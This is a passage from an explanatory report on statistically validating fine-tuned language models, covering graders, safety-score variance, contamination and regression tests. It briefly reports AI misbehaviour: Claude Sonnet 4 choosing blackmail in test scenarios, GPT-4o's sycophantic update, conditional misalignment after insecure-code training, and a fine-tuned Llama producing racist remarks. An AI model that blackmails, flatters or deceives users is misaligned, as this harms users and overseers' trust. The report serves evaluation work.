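Fine-tuning can spoil a test in much the same way as a probe. Suppose another language model grades the company's 2,000 support questions, and the engineers checked this grader only on the reference model's answers, which were full paragraphs. The fine-tuned assistant may now answer in the engineers' shorthand. Let *p* be the share of answers that are really right, *s* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

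$$\text{measured score} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

With a perfect grader (*s* = 1, *f* = 0), an assistant that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. If the same assistant answers in shorthand and the grader accepts only three quarters of its right answers, it scores 60%. So the grader could account for the whole drop in the running example. A change in output format could too, if the assistant still reaches the right answers but no longer writes them in a usable form.

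### Ability, format or grader

The most informative check is to read a sample of the flipped items. If 20 of 50 newly wrong answers are actually right, about 40% (give or take 14 points) of all newly wrong answers are grading errors. The company should also read some newly right answers and some whose scores didn't change, because corrections to newly wrong answers can only raise the new model's score. Ideally the readers wouldn't know which model wrote each answer, though the shorthand may reveal it.

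Another check is to score the same stored answers with a second grader or extractor (the rule that picks the final answer out of the text). In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems once, and three extractors scored the same text. The score was 90.4% when the extractor took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for certain phrases or an equals sign. If the gap between the reference model and the fine-tuned one changes a lot with the extractor, part of the gap comes from how the answers are formatted.

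Format can also exaggerate gains. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning, although spot checks found correct reasoning. Most tasks required a final line in a fixed form, which the model didn't reliably write. Part of any later improvement would come from learning to write that line. The company's test of log diagnoses has the same weakness if it requires the engineers' format, because the reference model never learned it.

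Some answers fail because they reach the length limit before they finish, and a line of code can count these without any judgement. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model gained 15.9 points on MMLU in a later training stage, while the share of its answers that were cut off fell from 33.7% to 7.9%.

The company can also repeat the test with a few worked examples in the prompt, using the same examples for both models. If the score recovers, the assistant still has the ability and mainly needed to see the expected form. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found a loss of 3.1 points after fine-tuning when every model used the same raw-text format, but only 1.6 points when each used its best prompt format.

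The closest evidence for a model trained on short answers comes from *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026). They fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 questions with brief factual answers, once for each of two subjects. Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. The score on MMLU, which was measured by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, fell by 0.4 points. On one reasoning benchmark, the share of answers that the extractor couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. The typical response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. One model was asked to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, and it wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

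The engineers' terse diagnoses could easily have this effect. Customers would still be worse off, as with answers hidden inside code, but knowing the cause suggests a repair. Shi and colleagues cut the average decline across five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4 by also training on the original model's own answers to general instructions, a form of replay. Replay text generated from only a start-of-text marker, as in the Verilog experiment described earlier, left a decline of 9.2 points in their set-up.

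### How much safety scores vary

Safety scores can change even when nothing important about the training or the test has changed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and leaving out any about safety. They trained every combination of model and dataset for five epochs with five random seeds, and kept a checkpoint from each epoch. They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a language model judged whether the checkpoint had fulfilled them.

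After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama runs with the same data and settings but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single checkpoint five times at a temperature of 0.7, and generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Running only the reference model twice, as suggested earlier, may therefore underestimate the noise, so the company should run the fine-tuned model twice as well.

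Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. Harmfulness still rose well above the original model's in all four combinations of model and temperature, so a single run could show that safety had got worse, but not reliably by how much.

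A single response can be just as misleading. Fraser and colleagues give an example in which a fine-tuned Llama model's first response reprimanded a user for requesting abusive remarks about Asian students, but the same model produced racist remarks about them on another attempt.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common such reversals are in four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned further. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature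 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The instability was concentrated in particular subjects. Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests.

The training seed also affects ability scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. They calculate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes would take about 11 runs of each.

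To validate one checkpoint, the company needs to run the test on it repeatedly. The 11 training runs are unnecessary because the company can test that checkpoint directly.

### Why a safety score needs a capability score beside it

A model can also seem less safe because its answers no longer make sense. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings each. They tested the checkpoint from every epoch on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks.

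One dataset, ARC, consists of science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, Qwen3 4B often answered safety questions with a single letter too. These replies can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many of them as unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate was 27.0% for the original model and 48.7% for the fine-tuned version that was most accurate on ARC. A judge that only checks whether the model complied would probably make the opposite error and count every single-letter reply as a refusal, which would make a broken model look safe.

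Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, alongside each safety score. They computed it with GPT-2. For the company, high perplexity is a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't prove them incoherent. Error codes would be unpredictable to an old general model like GPT-2 even in a sound diagnosis.

Their larger argument is that developers should choose training settings by how well the model does its new task, and only then compare safety. Otherwise a method can look safe because it has prevented the model from learning. They tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts finished LoRA weights towards the direction in which the model's original chat and safety training had moved it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics problems:

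| Version | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The most accurate SafeLoRA version is a better choice than the version with the best safety score, which learned little mathematics. The most accurate version learned almost as much as ordinary LoRA and gave less than half as many harmful answers. But when Qwen3 8B was trained on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and raised harmfulness.

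Conclusions also depended on the benchmark. By the end of its mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

The results also depended on the judge. When Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the compliance rate measured by SORRY-Bench's own judge rose. Both could be correct, since a model can comply with a bad request in a harmless way. The difference in judges may also explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Fraser and colleagues, who used the SORRY-Bench judge, found that harmfulness stayed level or rose with more epochs, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who used Llama Guard, mostly found that it rose in the first two epochs and then fell.

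### How far to trust a judge

Published figures for agreement between judges vary widely. The two judges in Larsen's study gave the same verdict 89.1% of the time, but most answers were refusals, so judges assigning verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time. Han and Takahashi had three models judge about 280,000 responses on fifteen benchmarks, and all three agreed on about 22% of them. Two of those judges were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones would presumably agree more often.

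Two judges can reach similar totals and still disagree on individual responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared human and GPT-4o verdicts on 300 responses from fine-tuned models. People marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. They must have disagreed on at least 14 responses, and possibly many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. An unchanged average can hide changes in individual test items in the same way.

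*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. They are probably poor at spotting bad technical advice too, such as switching off a certificate check, so the company should have its own engineers read a sample of the model's technical answers.

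### A minimum design for the company

The company should test both models with the same prompt, temperature and length limit that customers get. If customers can change the temperature, the company should test the range they can choose. For a refusal test of 400 requests at a temperature of 0.7, collecting five answers per request from each model gives 4,000 answers. Two judges from different developers then produce 8,000 verdicts, which costs little compared with the training. Both judges should score the reference model's answers again alongside the new ones, because a judge may have changed since the original validation.

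People should read the answers the judges disagree on and a random sample of the rest, since two judges can make the same mistake. If the judges disagree on 10% of the answers, people will have about 400 to read, plus the sample. The company should report each safety score alongside the support score and the share of answers in the safety test that make sense. The five answers to each request are not independent, so the later comparison has to use a paired significance test that groups them by request.

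### When the training data resemble the test

The opposite error is to pass a model whose score rose because its training data resemble the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They took half of the 250 items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, wrote four reworded versions of each, and mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000 examples. The training data contained no versions of the other half, yet after ten epochs three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on that half than the same models trained without the reworded puzzles.

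Holding back some test items is not enough if the training data contain items very similar to the rest of the test. In one model, Olmo 3, the advantage on unseen puzzles appeared only after epoch 5, so a short trial run could miss it. Standard filters mainly match shared strings of text and rarely catch reworded items. The best filter the researchers tried removed 6.5% of the known duplicates on one programming benchmark.

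They recommend adding a control benchmark from the same field, because a real improvement in ability should show up there too. Their own controls were imperfect. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the control for MuSR, so the lack of change there is weak evidence that nothing transferred. For a programming benchmark, training on reworded items also raised the control score, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that some of what the model learned was more generally useful.

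One recurring fault may produce hundreds of nearly identical records in the company's logs, and a random split would put some in training and others in the test set. The company should hold out whole faults or a later period instead. If it replays old support questions, it also needs to remove reworded versions of the 2,000 test questions, since customers often ask the same thing in different words.

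Safety training can have the same effect. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Training on thousands of similar scenarios, with carefully written good responses, cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to about 3% but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller and quite different dataset, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on a broader assessment. If the company adds refusal examples to repair its assistant, it should check the repair on harmful requests of a different kind from those in the examples.

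*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) removes test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data before it measures emergent misalignment, so that the training task doesn't count as a broader change. It also drops any category left with fewer than 100 items. The removed items are still worth scoring separately. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when a system prompt about coding came first, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The company should therefore ask some of its open-ended safety questions in prompts that look like logs.

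### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that passed its tests but that OpenAI still had to withdraw. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. The formal test results were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release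 test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the A/B test also used such ratings as a measure of success, it partly tested the model on what the training had rewarded. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour was sound.

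The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates.

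OpenAI published no test scores for the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how easily a sycophancy test would have caught it. The update also involved routine training on broad data, which is very different from training for twenty epochs on logs. But the support company could still copy the easiest remedy by having its support staff use the new assistant for a few days, and agreeing beforehand that a complaint several of them share will block the release until someone has investigated it.

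## Comparing the new model with the old one statistically

A fall from 80% to 60% on 2,000 questions is clearly real even without a statistical test, but smaller drops are harder to judge. Suppose the company retrains the support assistant with gentler settings, chooses a checkpoint using separate questions, and then runs it on the 2,000-question test. The new model gets 1,560 answers right (78%), compared with the reference model's 1,600 (80%). The 2-point drop may be a real loss or just luck, because another 2,000 questions, or another run on the same ones, would have given slightly different scores.

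### Counting only the answers that changed

Both models should answer the same questions under the same settings, so that the company can compare them question by question. Suppose that out of 2,000 answers, 130 went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. The other 1,780 questions had the same result for both models, so they can't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 220 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The company needs to calculate the probability of getting at least 130 heads in 220 tosses.

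The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact, one-sided version at Amazon to check whether a model has got worse. Let *b* be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. The p-value is the probability that at least *b* of the flips would go from right to wrong if the models were equally good:

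$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If only ten answers had flipped, eight of them from right to wrong, *p* would be (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.055, just above the customary limit of 0.05. With 130 of 220 flips from right to wrong, *p* is about 0.004, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The test can be approximated with z = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 40/√220 ≈ 2.7. A one-sided result is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.645.

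Someone who has only the two percentages must treat them as independent, as if each model had answered its own set of 2,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is then 1.29 points instead of 0.74, z is only 1.55, and the company doesn't detect the loss. The independent calculation allows for one model getting easier questions, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between public models and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

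McNemar's test also assumes that the flips are independent. If 50 questions concern the same billing feature, one change in the model may flip many of them together, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated questions would. The usual correction divides the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per topic and ρ is the correlation between score changes within a topic. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Kotawala found a median ρ of only 0.001, but one pair of models reached 0.036. If the company's test had 40 topics of 50 questions and a ρ of 0.036, the design effect would be 2.8 and z would fall from 2.7 to 1.6, just short of significance.

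The refusal test collects five answers per request, so the company should average each model's five scores for each request and take the difference between the two averages. A permutation test then randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times and counts how often chance alone produces a drop at least as large as the observed one. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that runs both this test and McNemar's.

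*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. It cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the company's pipeline did the same, its z of 2.7 should have been between 1.1 and 1.6, so comparing the reference model with itself is worth the small extra effort.

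### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real drop of a given size. For *N* questions, a true drop δ and a flip rate *f* (the share of all questions whose result changes), Kübler and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{power} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{N/f}\right)$$

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The flip rate in the example is 220/2,000, or 11%. With 2,000 questions, the company has an 85% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop but only a 38% chance of detecting a 1-point drop. To find the number of questions that gives 80% power, one can rearrange the formula:

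$$N = f\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a 1-point drop requires about 6,800 questions. That number quadruples if the drop is half as large and doubles if the flip rate doubles. More flips make a drop of the same size harder to detect because most of them cancel out and only add noise.

Ordinary power calculators can underestimate how many questions a comparison needs. Kotawala shows that a natural shortcut for paired data gives about half the required number when used with three of five common formulas and tools. For models scoring 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the shortcut gives 515 questions, but the two-sided test needs 1,028.

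### From compression to fine-tuning

Kübler and colleagues designed their method for changes that make a model cheaper or faster to run, not for fine-tuning. They tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions flipped | Drop in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
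| Different hardware | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |

Even repeating the same command at temperature 0 flipped 331 results, all but three of them on mathematics problems, where 6.6% of results changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change the total slightly, occasionally enough to change a token. The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same number of questions, but only one lost accuracy, so the company needs the direction of the flips as well as their number to judge a loss.

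The smallest drop that Kübler and colleagues detected with McNemar's test on all the questions together was 0.3 points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 8-bit cache and attention. Out of 20,282 questions, 453 went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, which gives a *p* of 0.025. By their power formula, however, a test of this size would detect such a drop only about 64% of the time. They also ran two other tests on each model and flagged the model if any of the three gave a *p* below 0.05. A strict correction for three tests would raise the *p* of 0.025 to 0.075, which is above that threshold.

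The mathematics carries over to fine-tuning unchanged, because McNemar's test makes no assumption about why an answer flipped. But fine-tuning usually flips more answers. Adding up both directions in Harmon and colleagues' chance-adjusted figures gives 3% of items for Intellect-2, which training barely changed, 22% for the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, and 33% for OpenMath2. Some of these flips are noise, since the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. With 80% power, the company would need roughly these numbers of questions:

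| Flip rate | To detect a 2-point drop | To detect a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (the 70-billion-parameter Llama) | 650 | 2,600 |
| 11% (the running example) | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 22% (instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B) | 3,400 | 13,600 |
| 33% (OpenMath2) | 5,100 | 20,400 |

A test of 2,000 questions is therefore adequate for a light fine-tune and too small for a heavy one, unless the loss is large.

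Kübler and colleagues' advice to remove questions that are unlikely to flip is poorly suited to fine-tuning. Their reason is that such questions take time and add no signal. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and dropped most of those whose result never changed. The remaining 6,807 included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache and attention. Compression acts much like random noise, so it mostly affects questions on which the model's results already varied. But fine-tuning on logs might well make the model fail questions that the reference model got right every time, and the company would most want to know about those losses.

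Flips between trained versions seem hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of public models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a small programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old ones had solved. Low confidence in the old model predicted new errors fairly well on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, and less well on a second multiple-choice test, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75. On the programming test, which has open answers, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, little better than chance. The support test also has open answers, so the company should keep all 2,000 questions rather than select those on which the old model had low confidence.

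A small *p* also doesn't show what caused the drop. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its score fell from 57% to 18%. They attributed much of the drop to an apparent bug in the serving software, because the same weights scored far higher in other software. With a fine-tuned model, the first causes to rule out are problems with the grader and the answer format.

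### "No significant drop" is not a pass

Many teams accept a new model if a test finds no significant drop. Under this rule, a worse model is more likely to pass a smaller test, because the test is less likely to detect the drop. If the company had used only 200 questions, with 13 answers going from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 2 points, but *p* would be 0.26 and the model would pass. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used a sample of 400, advises reading such a result as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than as no effect.

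A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. Before testing, the company sets a margin Δ, the largest loss at which the new model is still acceptable. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn it. In practice, the company calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss and accepts the model only if this bound is below the margin:

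$$\frac{b-c}{N} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/N}}{N} < \Delta$$

In the running example, the bound is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.74, or about 3.2 points. This exceeds the margin of 3 points, so the model fails. The true loss may well be below 3 points, but the company hasn't shown that it is.

The two rules can disagree in both directions, as these three tests show, each with a flip rate of 11%:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | *p* | Upper bound on the loss | "No significant drop" rule | 3-point margin |
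|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 9 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 5.9 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 130 | 90 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 3.2 | Fail | Fail |
| 20,000 | 1,150 | 1,050 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.9 | Fail | Pass |

In the last row, the new model is almost certainly a little worse, but the loss is too small to matter to this company. A good model is more likely to pass a non-inferiority test when the test has more questions. If the true loss were 1 point, about 1,700 questions would give the new model an 80% chance of passing at a 3-point margin. If it were 2 points, only 1 point below the margin, the same chance would again take about 6,800.

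The margin should depend on how much harm a drop in accuracy would do. If customers ask 10,000 questions a day, a 3-point drop means 300 more wrong answers a day, and the support manager can judge better than the engineers whether that is tolerable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixes its margin before looking at the data and notes that US regulators require the same in drug trials. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports choosing its 3-point margin afterwards. Two of its non-inferiority tests gave a *p* of 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have changed the result. The company has to fix its margin before it sees the results, as with the forgetting budget.

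Adding questions until the model passes makes a false pass more likely, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. Some methods stay valid however often the results are checked, but they need more data. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, one such method required 2.15 times as many questions. It is simpler to decide on a larger set of fresh questions, run both models on it once, and accept the result.

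### Failures too rare to compare

McNemar's test is of little use for very rare failures. Suppose the reference model refused all 400 requests in the refusal test and the new model complied with three. All three changes are for the worse, but the one-sided *p* is 1/8, or 0.125. When every change is for the worse, it takes five to bring *p* below 0.05, so a company that waited for significance would ignore four new harmful answers.

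For such failures, the company should set an absolute limit instead. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, makes this probability 0.05, and solving for *r* gives almost exactly

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 400 requests with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.75%, or 1 in 133. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 requests without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. One failure in *n* requests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

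These bounds apply to requests drawn from the same population as the test. People trying to get harmful answers will look for requests that work, so their success rate could be much higher. Asking each of the 400 requests five times doesn't give 2,000 independent trials. If the judge recognises only 80% of harmful answers and flags none, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.94% for 400 requests.

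### Many measures at once

The company will also test refusals, truthfulness, several languages and more. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs a *p* below 0.0025, so the support result of 0.004 no longer counts as significant. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest *p* with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first *p* that exceeds its threshold.

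Corrections for multiple comparisons make sense when a false alarm is the main worry, but they also make real losses harder to detect. With 20 tests, detecting a 1-point drop with 80% power would take about 14,600 questions per test instead of 6,800.

If the new model has to pass every non-inferiority test, the company doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to protect customers from a bad model. A model that has lost too much in just one ability can be accepted only if it passes the test of that ability by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are. But each added test makes a good model more likely to fail at least one. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 95% raises the overall chance to 60%. The company should therefore set margins only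 for the few abilities that matter and use the other results only to decide what to investigate.

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one overall test. The pooled test adds up all the flips and applies McNemar's test once. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant drop and simulates how large the worst drop would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into −2Σ ln *p*ᵢ, which is large when several of them are small. In their simulations, the pooled test worked best when every benchmark declined, and the max-drop test worked best when only one did.

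Their results show that pooling can hide a loss on one benchmark. When they stored the 8-billion-parameter Llama's weights at 8 bits, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. The pooled test found no significant change (*p* = 0.21), but the other two tests gave *p*-values of about 0.013. On 1,192 hard science questions, 17 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, but the much larger benchmarks hid this loss in the pooled result. Pooling 400 refusal requests with 2,000 support questions would hide a drop in refusals in the same way.

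The problem also arises when a company compares many models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, warns that claims about which of several models is better are valid only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* corrects for all 276 possible pairs of its 24 models, which covers any pair picked after seeing the results.

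Multiple testing is also a problem when the models are compared on individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. Each model answers each question many times, and the change in a question's score counts as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. On 2,000 questions, this rule would flag about 100 even if nothing had changed, so it works better for choosing which questions to read than for counting losses.

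### Small losses that add up

The company will probably fine-tune the assistant again when its products change. If it tests each update only against the version before, every update can pass while the total loss keeps growing. Suppose each update really costs 1 point, the margin is 3 points, and every comparison uses 2,000 questions with a flip rate of 11%. These are the chances of passing:

| Update | Total loss so far | Tested against the previous version | Tested against the original |
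|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 point | 85% | 85% |
| Second | 2 points | 85% | 38% |
| Third | 3 points | 85% | 5% |
| Fourth | 4 points | 85% | 0.1% |

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, the standard can drop a little with every approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a long series of updates to software that decides whether a patient has a disease, to see whether the same thing could happen there. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 0.05, and at least one of them improved.

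In one simulation, each proposed update lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the next did the reverse. Every step was acceptable by itself, but each pair of steps lowered both measures by 0.0125. In another, the proposed updates first improved steadily and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, with these final sensitivities:

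| Policy | Compares each update with | Slowly worsening updates | Updates that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | – | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BABR | Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The Reset policy allowed bio-creep, approving about nine updates on average while both measures fell by about 0.07. The Baseline policy prevented bio-creep but did badly in the second simulation. The original model in that simulation was weak, so almost any update could outperform it, and the policy kept approving updates that were worse than versions already in use.

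Feng and colleagues propose two policies, BAC and BABR. Both test an update against every approved version, starting with the oldest, and reject it at the first failure. BAC, short for "bad approval count", also limits the expected number of wrong approvals over a period. In the simulations, it allowed an average of 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, and each new proposal used up part of that allowance. A company that proposed 15 updates in one window would have to test each at a significance level of about 0.013 instead of 0.05. BABR limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a developer whose updates are clearly better earns a larger allowance.

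The stricter policies approve good updates more slowly. When every proposed update was much better than the last, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 0.753 with BAC, 0.757 with BABR and 0.771 with Reset, though all three ended at about 0.80. That difference seems small for a company that updates its assistant a few times a year.

The support company could adopt the central idea without the full procedure by testing each update against both the original reference model and the best version approved since. This would show whether small losses have added up since the original and whether the update has lost any of the gains made since then. The company has to keep the original weights as well as their scores so that it can run the original on new questions and in the current serving software, which keeps every comparison paired. As new versions move further from the original, more answers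 will flip, so comparisons with it will need more questions.

Each update also needs to be tested on fresh questions. Feng and colleagues tested each update on data collected after its developer had proposed it. If the company uses the same 2,000 questions for every update, it will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on them. Even the policies that Feng and colleagues proposed broke down in the simulations when the ranking of the models kept changing, as it might if customers began asking about quite different products. For medical software, they suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

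## When law and company policy require new validation

A company may skip the comparisons described so far unless someone requires them. Several laws and company policies require new checks after a model changes, but depending on the rule, the trigger may be the amount of computation, a new purpose, a departure from an agreed plan or a rise in capability. The hypothetical support company could train its assistant for all 4,000 steps and lose 20 points of accuracy without triggering any of these rules.

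### The EU's one-third criterion

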